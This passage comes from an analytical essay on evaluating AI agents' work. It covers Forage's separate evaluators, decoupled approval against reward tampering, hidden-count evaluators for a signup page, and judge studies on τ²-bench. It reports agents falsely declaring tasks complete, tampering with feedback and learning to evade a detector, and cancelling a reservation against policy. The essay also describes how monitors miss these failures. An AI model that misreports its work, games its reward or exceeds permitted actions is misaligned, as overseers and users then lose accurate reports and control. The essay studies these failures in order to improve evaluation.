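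| What does the executor know of the standard? | The public contract, its coverage and the gaps | All the agreed tests | The task description, then the grader's feedback |
| Who can end the run? | The evaluator, or the harness at its limits | The evaluator decides whether each sprint passes | The grader, the user, or the harness at its limits |

The evaluators also differ in what they remember. Forage's evaluator keeps its own history throughout a run, so it can notice that its total has risen from 80 to 200 and may still change. A fresh Outcomes grader has no earlier verdict that could bias it, but it can't detect such a trend on its own.

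### An earlier version of the idea

Researchers were trying to stop agents from influencing their own feedback well before these systems existed. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn by trial and error from a supervisor's scores. Such an agent may learn to interfere with the scores instead of doing the task.

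In decoupled approval, the agent chooses two possible actions at each step, independently of each other. It carries out one, a, and asks the supervisor to score the other, k. It learns only from that score. If a tampers with the scoring system, the score for k goes up, but the increase doesn't teach the agent to favor a, because k was chosen independently.

Let δ(k) be the supervisor's true approval of k, and let c(a) be the amount that the action taken adds to the score. Then

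observed score for k = δ(k) + c(a)

Because the agent chose a and k independently, c(a) has the same average whichever k the agent asks about. It therefore cancels when the agent compares two possible actions:

average score for k₁ − average score for k₂ = δ(k₁) − δ(k₂)

Suppose the agent can either work, which deserves 5 points, or press a button, which deserves none but adds 10 to whatever score appears next. If it presses the button half the time, the button adds 5 points on average:

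| | Work | Press the button |
|---|---|---|
| True approval | 5 | 0 |
| Score when the agent asks about the action it takes | 5 | 10 |
| Average score with decoupled approval | 10 | 5 |

The agent learns to press the button when it gets ordinary feedback, but it learns to work under decoupled approval because both scores then include the same average bonus.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score whichever action the agent asks about. It also assumes that the supervisor can judge an action's long-term value from a description, before seeing what happens. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering break the first assumption. For example, if an agent can replace every score with the same number, no method can learn from the scores.

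They tested the idea in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples and the positions of movable blocks stored the feedback. An agent could change its score by pushing the blocks:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

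Most of the improvement came from switching to approval, which removes the incentive to set up future chances to tamper. Decoupling then brought tampering down to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. These figures average only two training runs per method, and a trained network stood in for the human supervisor. The researchers also tried punishing an ordinary agent whenever a detector flagged tampering. The agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered in 84% of episodes.

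The proof doesn't apply to Forage or to Anthropic's systems. Their evaluators judge the executor's work, so the action and the feedback aren't independent. Self-serving criteria also violate the assumption that tampering adds the same amount to every score. If the estimate is 120 articles, the max rule adds 84.1 percentage points to the score of a collection with 159 of 1,000 articles, but nothing to the score of a complete collection.

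## Did separation produce accurate completion reports in the Forage experiments?

Xie compared agents with and without separate roles only in the first version of Forage, V1. Every experiment on the second version, V2, kept the roles separate and tested whether agents work better with notes from earlier runs. The V1 experiments therefore bear more directly on whether separation produced accurate completion reports, but Xie reports the V2 experiments in far more detail.

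### V1: 15.9% and 98.8%

V1's agents had to collect government announcements and historical publications from archives. Xie summarises the results in the later report on V2:

| Arrangement | Reported coverage | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 100% | 15.9% |
| The executor writes its own scoring script | At least 100% | Not given |
| Full Forage | "Calibrated", with no figure | 98.8% |

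A completion report is accurate if reported coverage matches recall. The single agent's report was wrong by 84.1 percentage points. For the second arrangement, the ablation that allowed rules such as max(E, C), there is no figure for recall, so the size of the error is unknown. The agent may have collected most of the archive.

The full system's reports may have been accurate, but its recall was so high that a program that printed "100% complete" after every run would also have come within 1.2 points of the actual recall. A run that found 60% of an archive and reported about 60% would be better evidence, but Xie doesn't describe one.

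The summary also leaves out how many runs there were, which model did the work, and whether the 15.9% comes from one archive or both. The most serious omission is how Xie determined the true totals. If those totals came from the same site maps and indexes that Forage's evaluator consulted, an article missing from those sources would not have lowered the 98.8% figure. This is hard to check because the report's reference for V1 gives what looks like a submission number instead of a published paper's identifier.

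Besides separating the roles, full Forage also added an explicit search for the total, repeated rounds and gap reports. A single agent told to find the site's index first might have done much better than 15.9%. A difference of 83 points in recall is hard to attribute to chance, so V1 is reasonable evidence that the combination of changes helped, but weak evidence that separating the roles was the reason.

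### V2's runs

In V2, the executor and the evaluator each write down lessons after a run, and both agents in the next run receive the accumulated notes. In one early note, an agent warned that TechPowerUp, a large database of graphics cards, blocks automated visitors.

The main task was to list NVIDIA desktop graphics cards. Xie ran it six times in each of three conditions. Claude Opus 4.6 started with no notes and had built up 54 by the end. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 did one set of runs starting without notes and another starting with Opus's notes.

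| | Opus | Sonnet without notes | Sonnet with Opus's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported coverage, mean | 99.7% | 93.1% | 98.6% |
| Reported coverage, range | 98.0–100% | 90.7–96.5% | 92.5–100% |
| Rounds, mean | 4.0 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Cost per run, mean | $5.05 | $9.40 | $5.13 |
| Final denominator, range | 265–303 | 320–411 | 266–359 |

The notes seem to have helped Sonnet a good deal. Its costs fell by 45% and its rounds by 36% (which Xie rounds up to half). Without notes, it spent several rounds repairing data it had misread from Wikipedia tables, whereas with them it started from a list of cards written directly into its script and searched for the few that were missing. This result is useful for understanding how to pass on experience, but it can't show what separation adds, because all 18 runs had a separate evaluator.

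Xie also ran the protein task six times with Opus, and ran two problems from First Proof, a set of research-level mathematics questions, in all three conditions.

### A total that grew from 285 to 303

The Opus runs on graphics cards show an evaluator revising its own standard as the work went on:

| Run | First total | Final total | Reported coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 285 | 100% |
| 2 | 285 | 303 | 98.0% |
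| 3 | 295 | 274 | 100% |
| 4 | 256 | 269 | 100% |
| 5 | 255 | 273 | 100% |
| 6 | 252 | 265 | 100% |

In the second run, the evaluator set the total at 285 for two rounds, then raised it to 295 and finally to 303 as it refined its definition of a product. Coverage fell in the last round, although the system hadn't lost any records. The final figure of 98.0% works out to 297 cards out of 303. If the evaluator had kept the total at 295, those 297 cards would have scored slightly over 100%, and it could have declared the collection complete.

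In five of the six runs, the final total was between 5% and 12% higher than the first. In the third run, the evaluator cut its total from 295 to 262 after finding that it had counted some cards twice, then raised it to 274. The upward revisions are V2's best evidence that an evaluator can correct a total that starts too low. But they were small compared with the single agent's error in V1, and at least some of them came from changing what counted as a card rather than from finding cards that a search had missed.

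### An 89% that was really 33.9%

The most convincing correction came from a Sonnet run without notes. In the third round, the scoring script reported 89% coverage. The evaluator then checked the data and found that 88.1% of the records had a date where the product name should have been, because the executor's program had shifted the columns of a table. The evaluator put the true coverage at 33.9%.

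(The two percentages are compatible if the file held nearly three times as many records as the evaluator's total. That is plausible, since Sonnet collected between 406 and 3,743 raw records per run when it had no notes.)

Xie credits the evaluator's independence from the executor. That may be part of the explanation, but separation did not prevent the false 89% score, which came from a script the evaluator itself had written. Opening the file and reading the records exposed the error, and the executor could also have done that. A single agent might have been less inclined to look, but V2 had no single agent for comparison.

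The evaluators also found real mathematical mistakes. On the harder First Proof problem, one noticed that the executor had applied a theorem about independent random matrices to matrices that weren't independent. Another showed by computation that the executor's construction failed on a graph with five points. V2 didn't test whether the executor would have found these errors by rechecking its own proof.

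### Percentages of different totals

V2's coverage figures can't show whether its completion reports were accurate, because each run's coverage is a percentage of that run's own final total. The second Opus run scored 98% with 297 cards, and the sixth scored 100% with 265. If the second run's total was right, the sixth run found at most 87% of the cards. If the sixth run's total was right, at least 32 of the second run's records weren't separate products.

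Xie acknowledges that these percentages aren't comparable between runs. But the report's headline result is based on comparing them. It is the gap between Opus's and Sonnet's mean coverage, which shrinks from 6.6 points to 1.1 with notes.

The protein task could have been a better test because its total was better defined. Five Opus runs settled on a total of 28 proteins and reported 100%. The sixth settled on 30 and reported 99.9%. If the two extra proteins belonged in the collection, the first five runs reported 100% when their recall was 93% or less. If they didn't, the sixth run's total was wrong. A biologist could probably determine which in an afternoon, but Xie doesn't report an outside check.

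In mathematics, the denominator was the number of criteria the evaluator had written. On the easier problem this was usually seven, and Sonnet scored 100% in all 12 of its runs. Xie did not compare the solutions with the known answers, which the benchmark's creators had withheld, so the score shows only that the solutions satisfied the evaluator. The standard also changed from run to run. The script in the first Opus run mostly searched for keywords, while the script in the sixth made 31 checks, including precise numerical tests. The first run ended at 83.2%, and the evaluator stopped there because it blamed the shortfall, perhaps correctly, on its own keyword search.

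Sonnet's totals without notes were probably too high, which is the opposite of denominator blindness. Even the lowest, 320, was above the highest Opus total. Xie attributes this to Sonnet's failure to remove duplicates. The duplicates could also inflate the number collected, so a list reported as 93% complete might be nearly complete or missing many cards. Every one of these runs had a separate evaluator, which still didn't produce a reliable total.

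On the project page, Xie calls the full spread of 265 to 411 "not a flaw but a feature", because reasonable people can disagree about what counts as a desktop graphics card. That is a fair defence of much of the range from 265 to 303, but not of the higher totals if they contain duplicates, since counting the same card twice doesn't reflect a different definition.

### Three runs that reached 266

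Sonnet's first run with Opus's notes ended with a total of 359. The fourth, fifth and sixth all ended with exactly 266.

Xie argues that the notes had calibrated the evaluator by defining a product precisely enough for separate runs to reach the same count. As evidence, he points out that 266 lies within the range Opus had found, and that the three runs built their lists differently. One began with 267 products written into its script, another began with 254 and searched the web for the rest, and the third began with 260 and used stricter rules for removing duplicates.

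The alternative explanation is anchoring, where the evaluators read the number 266 in their notes and stopped when they reached it. Xie concedes he can't rule this out, but thinks calibration fits the data better.

Xie calls the three runs independent because they shared no session, but the later ones could read the earlier ones' answer, so they are closer to one observation than to three. The evaluator in the sixth run defended its total of 266 on the ground that it "matches prior-run convergence". No Opus run had ended at 266, so the evaluator was evidently relying on notes from earlier Sonnet runs. A note from the fifth run also described the figure as "stable across runs".

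Opus's notes alone can't explain the agreement either, because the first Sonnet run also had them and reached 359. Still, it isn't very surprising that Sonnet landed within Opus's range after reading those notes. The Opus runs also weren't independent of one another, since all but the first inherited notes.

Anchoring doesn't fully explain the evaluators' totals. Opus's evaluators began their last three runs with totals between 252 and 256, although every earlier run had ended higher, so they weren't just copying the latest figure. The note from the fifth Sonnet run also recorded how the total had grown from 256 cards, first by seven variants and then by three more that the evaluator named. A later evaluator could have learned real information about variants from that note, as well as which number to expect.

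The records for these runs are also inconsistent. According to the main text, the fifth run stopped at 92.5% coverage, or about 246 of 266 cards, but that run's note gives 100% coverage at 266. Xie also reports that the second to sixth runs collected between 226 and 301 records, but 226 is too few for any of them, given their stated totals and coverage. These may be clerical errors, but they make it harder to draw conclusions from an exact match between three numbers.

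Even if the runs genuinely agreed, 266 could still be wrong. One of the notes contains an estimate that Wikipedia covers about 95% of the consumer desktop cards in TechPowerUp, the database that the agents couldn't open. Runs that all rely on Wikipedia can agree while omitting the same cards.

An experiment could distinguish the two readings. One group of new runs would receive the notes with the definitions but no totals, and another would receive the same definitions with a false total, such as 240. If the definitions explain the result, both groups should end near 266. If the evaluators are anchoring on the total in the notes, the second group should move towards 240.

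### How to isolate the effect of separation

Testing separation itself requires archives whose contents somebody outside the experiment already knows, and a single-agent condition with a fair chance of success. Four arrangements would separate the main possibilities:

| | Who does the work and who scores it? | Must the scorer look for an outside total? | Can each role see the other's scripts and reasoning? |
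|---|---|---|---|
| A | One agent does both | No | Yes |
| B | One agent does both | Yes | Yes |
| C | Two agents | Yes | Yes |
| D | Two agents | Yes | No |

Every arrangement would use the same model, tools and total budget, with no notes from earlier runs. The archive's full list would stay hidden from the agents and from anyone adjusting the system, like the audit material in *Who Grades the Grader?*

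The comparison should use the gap between reported coverage and recall. Some runs should end after only one or two rounds, so that recall varies widely and an agent can't look accurate by always reporting close to 100%.

V1 roughly compared A with D. If B were as accurate as D, the improvement would have come from looking for an outside total, which one agent could do alone. If C did better than B, a second agent would be worth having, and any further gain in D would come from hiding the scripts and reasoning.

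Cost probably isn't the obstacle. An Opus run on the graphics cards cost $5.05 on average, so ten runs of each arrangement would cost about $200. Xie, who paid for the experiments from a personal account, spent roughly $186 on the graphics-card, protein and easier mathematics runs combined. Six single-agent runs on the graphics cards would have added perhaps $30, though Xie still couldn't have measured recall without a known total for the cards.

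## What must a separate evaluator be able to see?

Xie's experiments changed several things at once, so they can't show whether an evaluator has to be a separate agent or only needs better evidence. In July 2026, independent researchers Hyundoo Park and Byungho Choi addressed this in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* They kept the agent, its tools and its task the same, and changed only the evaluator that accepted or rejected its work.

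An in-band evaluator sees only what the executor wrote or produced, while an out-of-band evaluator measures the outcome itself through a channel the executor can't write to. In the magazine example, a second agent that only counts the articles in the executor's folder is in-band, however strict it is. It would be out-of-band if it compared the folder with the publisher's own index.

The question came from a real web service that an agent ran for about six weeks. The agent judged its own progress and accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, signups and payments stayed flat or at zero.

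### A signup page with a hidden counter

In the experiment, the agent had to edit a small website so that more visitors would sign up. It could change the landing page, the marketing text and the steps a visitor went through.

A program simulated the visitors. It measured four features of each version: whether the page had a clear signup button, how much data it loaded, how many steps signing up took, and how long the text was. It converted these into a probability of signing up and counted the signups from a fixed group of visitors. Within a run, it used the same random numbers for every version, so only changes to the page could change the count.

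The agent couldn't see the count. The program ran on a separate network and held a secret string. Before every run, Park and Choi confirmed that they could fetch the string but the agent could not.

Each run had six cycles. In each one, the agent proposed a change and an evaluator accepted or rejected it. Accepted changes went live, and the system undid the rejected ones. Park and Choi ran each of three evaluators three times:

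- The agent's own claim. The system accepted any edit that the agent described as an improvement.
- A stronger model. It read the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact differences from the live version and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions told it to demand evidence, reject by default and beware of decorative additions.
- The hidden count. The system accepted a change only if signups rose.

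The page started with an average of 33.3 signups.

| Evaluator | Unhelpful changes accepted | Helpful changes accepted | Highest signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's claim | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 40% | 62.5% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The hidden count | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, including the 56% that brought no gain or reduced signups.

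The stronger model did slightly better. The percentages imply that it evaluated 10 unhelpful changes and 8 helpful ones, and accepted 4 of the unhelpful changes and 5 of the helpful ones. So 44% of the changes it accepted made the page worse, compared with 56% if it had accepted everything. It also rejected 37.5% of the helpful changes. Its two error rates add up to 0.775, compared with 1 for a coin toss.

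The evaluator's reasons were sensible. It accepted a restyled banner with a list of benefits because it considered this a clean change that would make signing up easier, but signups fell by 23. It rejected two rewrites that would have added 15 and 16 signups because it thought they had broken some links.

### From 33 signups to 104, then down to 91

The first run that relied on the agent's own claims shows how a page can get worse while every report is positive:

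| Cycle | Change | Signups afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 33 |
| 1 | Removed two steps before signup | 47 |
| 2 | Added a headline about benefits and a clear button | 95 |
| 3 | Removed a verification step | 104 |
| 4 | Added text above the button about other people using the service | 98 |
| 5 | Added an email box to the landing page | 97 |
| 6 | Added a quotation from a named customer | 91 |

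The original page had obvious faults, and fixing them worked. If the run had ended after three cycles, the agent's self-judgment would have looked perfectly reliable. The agent then added three things that marketing guides commonly recommend, and each one reduced signups. An evaluator using the hidden count would have rejected all three additions and left the page at 104.

The stronger model could have worked out the page's size and the length of its text. But neither the files nor its own knowledge included how strongly the simulated visitors would react to either. It could read its past verdicts, but had no information about which were right. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes the general problem that a judge's verdict rests on its prior assumptions if the deciding fact is missing from both the material supplied and the judge's own knowledge.

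### When the page itself answers the question

Park and Choi also ran a control task in which reading the page was enough. The page needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three signup steps, and between 40 and 80 words of text. Every evaluator received this list.

| Evaluator | Bad acceptances, signup task | Bad acceptances, control task |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's claim | 0.56 | 0.50 |
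| A stronger model | 0.44 | 0 |
| The hidden measurement | 0 | 0 |

The figures are the share of accepted changes that brought no improvement. The stronger model made no mistakes on the control task, but the agent's claims were almost as unreliable as before because the system never checked them against the list. This fits the result in *EvilGenie*, where the model judge succeeded and the evidence of cheating was usually visible in the code.

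The executor had written the page in both tasks. That didn't matter in the control task, which required only that the page contain an email field, so reading the page was enough to check it. Reading the page can't confirm that signups have risen, because an agent can write that when it is false.

The model's perfect score also depended on complete input. In an earlier version of the experiment, the system truncated the model's input, and 17% of the changes the model accepted were bad. That figure fell to zero when Park and Choi gave the model the complete files, the differences between versions and its earlier verdicts.

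The control task is useful but not perfectly matched to the signup task. Besides differing in where the evidence was, it was easier, because checking five listed items is easier than predicting how visitors will behave. A bad acceptance in the control task was also usually a harmless extra edit, whereas on the signup task it usually meant losing signups.

### Feedback without the numbers

The evaluator with access to the count also reported to the agent how many signups each change had gained or lost, which might have helped the agent choose its next change. Park and Choi therefore ran a version that reported only whether the system had accepted the change.

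The final count averaged 110.0 without the numbers and 113.0 with them. The runs overlapped heavily, ending between 104 and 122 without the numbers and between 92 and 130 with them. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from keeping good changes and undoing bad ones, although three runs could easily miss a moderate effect. If this holds up, an evaluator can keep its measurements private with little loss of benefit, which gives the executor less information to exploit.

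### Weaknesses of the signup experiment

The study is a pilot with one main task, one agent model and three runs per evaluator. More runs could change the order of the final counts.

The third evaluator had zero errors by definition. It accepted a change only if the count rose, and Park and Choi used the same count to decide whether accepting the change was a mistake. Accepting only increases also meant that its final count had to equal its highest. The informative results are the error rates of the other two evaluators and the difference between the two tasks.

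The error measure also changed. Park and Choi's preregistered draft plan counted an acceptance as an error only if signups stayed exactly the same. Every bad change accepted on the signup task reduced signups, so all three evaluators would have had zero errors under that definition. Park and Choi widened the definition to include decreases and disclosed the change. The new definition is more sensible, but the result is weaker evidence than a successful prediction under the original one would have been.

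A sceptic could also object that the researchers built a simulator in which plausible ideas fail. Park and Choi reply that real websites are like this too, citing research on online experiments in which, by some reports, about two-thirds of the ideas experts found plausible didn't improve their target measure. That evidence supports the direction of the result, but the size of the effect still depends on how the simulator weighted its four features.

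An out-of-band evaluator can accurately measure the wrong thing, and the signup count in this experiment was a questionable measure of success. When an agent removed email verification, the simulator recorded seven more signups. The stronger model had rejected the change because it would inflate the number of unverified accounts. That was a good reason, but the experiment counted the rejection as an error.

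Real outcomes are also noisier than simulated ones. Suppose 5% of a page's visitors sign up and a change would raise this to 5.2%. If 1,000 people see each version, the better version will show no improvement about four times in ten, and a rule that accepts only measured gains will reject it in those cases. Reducing that error to one in twenty would take about 65,000 visitors per version.

### An independent judge or independent evidence?

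A second model provides an independent judge and may not share the executor's preference for its own text, but it gains no new facts if it reads only the executor's files. Evidence is independent when the executor couldn't have changed it to suit the verdict. The signup experiment tested three of the four possible combinations:

| | Evidence from the executor | Evidence the executor can't alter |
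|---|---|---|
| The executor decides | 76.7 signups | Not tested |
| Something else decides | 86.7 signups | 113.0 signups |

The experiment did not test an agent that reads the hidden count and decides for itself whether to keep each change. If such an agent reached about 113 signups, independent evidence would be enough and the separate judge would add little. Xie's experiments don't test this case either.

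The judge might still matter, because the agents in Epoch AI's test couldn't alter their scores but misled readers by choosing which training runs to count.

### Judges that overlooked evidence

A judge given more evidence may not use it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied cases where an agent declares a task complete but the records show otherwise, which it calls false success.

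Advani examined 9,876 runs on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The agents failed in 1,730 of them and falsely declared success in 616 of those failures. On AppWorld, which tests agents on everyday apps such as email and payments, agents had recorded success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs where they recorded a verdict. He left out two agent designs that recorded success whenever they finished, so the 75.8% figure doesn't describe the whole benchmark.

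He then tested whether other models could spot the false successes on τ²-bench. Five models judged the runs under five sets of conditions, including one with a checklist and one without the agent's closing message. The best AUROC was 0.64. AUROC is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1.

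Some judges also received the full task specification, which listed the actions the agent should have taken. They could have compared that list with the transcript, but the best score in this condition was 0.632. Advani concludes that the judges had the information and failed to use it. The judges also treated confident language as a sign of success, giving more credit to an agent that falsely claimed to have finished than to one that admitted failure.

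That conclusion may be slightly too strong. Advani describes shortening each tool result to 300 characters when preparing the transcripts, so if the judges read the shortened versions, they may have missed relevant details. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also old by now. Still, the result counts against the view that a longer transcript and a second model are enough.

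A much simpler program did better with the same kind of transcript. It looked for words and pairs of words typical of false successes, and scored about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. Advani had trained it on runs whose real outcomes were known, so it had independent evidence during training but none when making predictions. It didn't transfer well between airline and retail tasks, where its score fell below 0.7.

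False success made up 3% of failures in τ²-bench's telecom tasks, compared with nearly half in the airline and retail tasks. In telecom, the simulated customer can also act on the system and check whether a fix has worked. This might discourage false claims, but Advani doesn't treat the lower rate as proof, because only the telecom tasks have this arrangement and they differ from the rest in other ways too.

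### A cancellation that should not have happened

The judge may be able to see what an agent did but not whether it was allowed. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a customer who asks an airline agent to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy doesn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, the conversation ends politely, and a model judge passes the run.

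Im ran 2,160 τ²-bench episodes and had two people, himself and a colleague, label 120 of them. They found 11 cases in which the agent had changed the database when it should have left it alone. He calls these premature commitments. In the main comparison, a judge using GPT-4.1-mini passed all 11, whether or not it had the policy. That judge read shortened transcripts, so Im repeated the test with complete ones and added stronger models:

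| Evaluator | Premature commitments passed, of 11 | Correct runs failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| A simple rule | 0 | 2 |

The judge could tell from the transcript, without access to the database, that the agent had cancelled the reservation. It also needed the policy and the ability to apply it. The policy made almost no difference to the smaller model, but it made GPT-5.6 Sol so strict that it marked most of the correct runs as failures.

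The simple rule compares whether the task called for a database change with whether one occurred. It relies on the benchmark's answer key to determine whether a change was called for, and a company using an agent would have to replace that key with its own list of permitted changes. The rule's perfect result also follows partly from Im's definition, which counted a case as a premature commitment only if the agent made a change where the answer key expected none. This is the same condition the rule detects. The rule missed 25 other runs in which the agent was supposed to make a change but got the details or timing wrong.

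When the GPT-4.1-mini judge evaluated the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but its verdicts matched the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time. Running a judge again is a poor way to check its verdict, because it will probably repeat any mistake.

Im also tried putting a model in front of the database to check each change before it happened. The model received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one run, the agent tried to modify an order, which the policy allowed because the order was still pending. The word "pending" came at about character 950, so the model didn't receive it. The model rejected the valid change five times, and the system ended the run without making it.

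### Letting the judge investigate

A judge can also look for evidence itself. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two models tools to search the web, query databases and inspect files and applications, then compared their verdicts with those of the same models reading only the supplied record. The F1 score rose from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Allowing more investigation steps also helped, but increasing reasoning effort didn't help consistently.

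These judges still made many mistakes, and tools didn't always make up for a weaker model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5 mini with them.

When someone can state the criterion exactly, a program may be a better evaluator than a model. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared automated verdicts with human ones on 120 computer tasks. A program that read the application's state matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, while a model judge that worked from the record of the run matched it on 95.

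Model judges can still be accurate if the record shows enough of the outcome. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), the best judge reached 90.9% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successful and failed runs. Its estimates of 24 agents' success rates closely tracked the human figures. Runs on a phone leave screenshots, which show the phone's state regardless of how the agent describes it.

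An evaluator can find things in the record that it can't find in the environment, and vice versa. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, tested this on harmful actions by agents, using the same model as judge throughout. Out of 127 harms, the judge caught 60% from the record alone and 78% from the environment alone. Flagging a run if either judgment found harm caught 86%. If an agent deletes a file, for example, a judge that sees only the final state may not know that the file existed, but the record shows the deletion.

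Giving one judge both the environment and the record made it investigate less. Over the same 150 runs, it made an average of 12.6 tool calls with both and 24.1 with only the environment. Setia and colleagues therefore recommend getting two separate verdicts and looking more closely when they disagree. On one benchmark, though, flagging a run whenever either judge objected raised false alarms from 6 to 15 out of 86 harmless runs. The study concerned harm, so a judge of completed work might behave differently, but the results suggest that an evaluator should check the outcome before reading the executor's account of it.

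*VeriCUA* (2026) describes a judge that can answer "success", "failure" or "uncertain". When it is uncertain, it sends a list of checks to a second agent, the probe, which inspects the live environment. The probe's instructions forbid it to finish or repair the work, because the judge might then credit the executor with the probe's work. The judge receives the findings and selected observations but not the full record of the probe's search.

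Asgari and colleagues' evaluators handle missing evidence similarly. If the system can't query the records an attempt left, the judges that depend on them return a neutral score of 0.5 and a note that they couldn't see the result. This happened in fewer than 1% of runs on AppWorld. It would probably happen more often in an open task, where an evaluator may find no index of the magazine.

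## Where can a count of what exists come from, if not from the agent?

An evaluator that can't find an index of the magazine can't tell how many articles are missing any better than the executor can. Having the evaluator supply the denominator instead of the executor helps only if the evaluator has a better count of what exists.

An official register or a database's own count is usually the best source. The next best are an answer key built by people, a set of known items withheld from the executor, and a second, independent search. If the category is vague, an honest evaluator can give only a range.

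### Registers and databases

A register gives a reliable total when the people who keep it also decide what belongs in it, as UniProt's curators do for the proteins in Xie's experiments. Registers of things that nobody has to report can be badly incomplete. Doctors in the United States don't have to report cases of ALS, a fatal nerve disease. According to *Prevalence of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis in the United States*, the three data sources behind the national registry identified 15,927 cases for 2014. Researchers used the overlap between those sources to estimate that another 12,578 cases, or 44.1% of the total, were missing. An agent that collected every registered case would report 100% coverage, but its recall would be about 56%.

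### Answer keys built by people

Like WideSearch, *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can produce complete lists. It has 900 questions written by expert annotators. In one, the agent must list every country with 1 to 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%. The answer is fixed because the question specifies World Bank data from 2023.

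Three reviewers researched the answers without seeing the key. The team then compared the results, resolved any disagreements, and discarded ambiguous questions.

The keys can still go out of date if a website changes or disappears. They can also omit a correct item that everyone missed, and an agent that finds it loses marks for precision. Discarding ambiguous questions makes the scoring fairer, but it leaves out tasks like the graphics cards, where deciding what to count is much of the difficulty. The benchmark scores only the final list, so it can't distinguish an agent that had good reason to stop from one that stopped at the right moment by luck.

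*CoverageBench* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) tests search systems rather than agents, and it counts facts instead of items. For each of its 334 topics, taken from seven existing datasets, it has a list of "nuggets" that a comprehensive answer should cover. For one dataset, people drew the nuggets from documents that the participants' own systems had retrieved, so the total leaves out any fact that none of those systems found. For two others, the nuggets came from human-written summaries, so the total leaves out any fact the summary's writer omitted.

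The benchmark must also determine which documents contain each nugget, and a language model made many of these judgments. On one dataset, 69% of the documents it credited with a nugget were relevant according to the original assessments. On another, it found 72% of the matches implied by human annotations. Samuel and colleagues inspected 60 of the apparent misses and found that only 17 were real, which would raise the 72% to nearer 90%. Errors like these affect how much credit a system gets. Nuggets missing from the list are harder to detect because there is nothing to compare the list with.

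### Withholding known items

An evaluator that doesn't know the total number of items may still know some of them. It can withhold these from the executor and check how many the executor finds.

*An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* used this approach to test search filters for medical trials. The known items came from 2,014 trials that published reviews had included, 1,456 of which were in Medline, a database of medical literature. The best filter retrieved 1,422 trials, which is 98% of those in Medline but only 71% of all those in the reviews.

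*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called the Target method. Reviewers read documents at random until they have found ten relevant ones. They then start a new search without giving the search program those ten, and stop when it has found them all. A search with 70% recall would find all ten only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028).

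That calculation works only if the ten items are a random sample. Ten articles that an evaluator remembers are probably well known, so almost any search would find them. But random sampling can be slow. If 2% of the documents are relevant, reviewers will read about 500 to find ten. If a magazine has no index, the evaluator has no list to sample from, but could look for references to its articles in other publications.

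### Estimating the total from two searches

Capture–recapture is a method from ecology. Researchers catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later make a second catch. If 20% of the second catch is marked, they probably marked about 20% of all the fish.

Two searches of an archive can work the same way. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of items that the two searches find, m the number that both find, and N the true total. If the searches are independent, the second should find the same share of the first search's items as it finds of the whole archive:

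m ÷ n₁ = n₂ ÷ N, so N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose one search finds 160 articles, another finds 200, and 32 appear in both. The second search found 20% of the first search's articles, so its 200 articles should be about 20% of the total, which makes the total 1,000.

Now suppose that 1,000 articles do exist, but both searches lean on the same sources and have 80 articles in common:

| | Independent searches | Searches that share sources |
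|---|---|---|
| Found by the first search | 160 | 160 |
| Found by the second search | 200 | 200 |
| Found by both | 32 | 80 |
| Estimated total | 1,000 | 400 |
| Different articles found | 328 | 280 |
| Reported coverage | 32.8% | 70% |
| Recall | 32.8% | 28% |

The shared sources reduce the number of different articles found and more than double the reported coverage. This error makes the work look more complete than it is, just as a self-serving denominator does. In the extreme case, both searches return the same 50 articles, so the estimated total is 50 × 50 ÷ 50 = 50, and the system reports 100% coverage.

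The error also makes the estimate look more precise. *Use of the capture-recapture technique* (Spoor, Airey and colleagues, 1996) gives a standard correction for small samples and a formula for the margin of error. In this example, these produce a 95% interval of about 710 to 1,250 for the independent searches and about 350 to 450 for the dependent ones. The second interval is much narrower and doesn't contain the true total.

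### When the assumptions fail

| Assumption | How it can fail | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| One search finding an article doesn't change the other's chance of finding it | Both searches use the same index | Too low |
| All articles are equally easy to find | Nothing links to part of the archive | Too low |
| The evaluator can recognise the same article in both lists | An article has two titles | Too high |
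| The archive doesn't change between searches | The publisher removes some articles and adds others | Too high |

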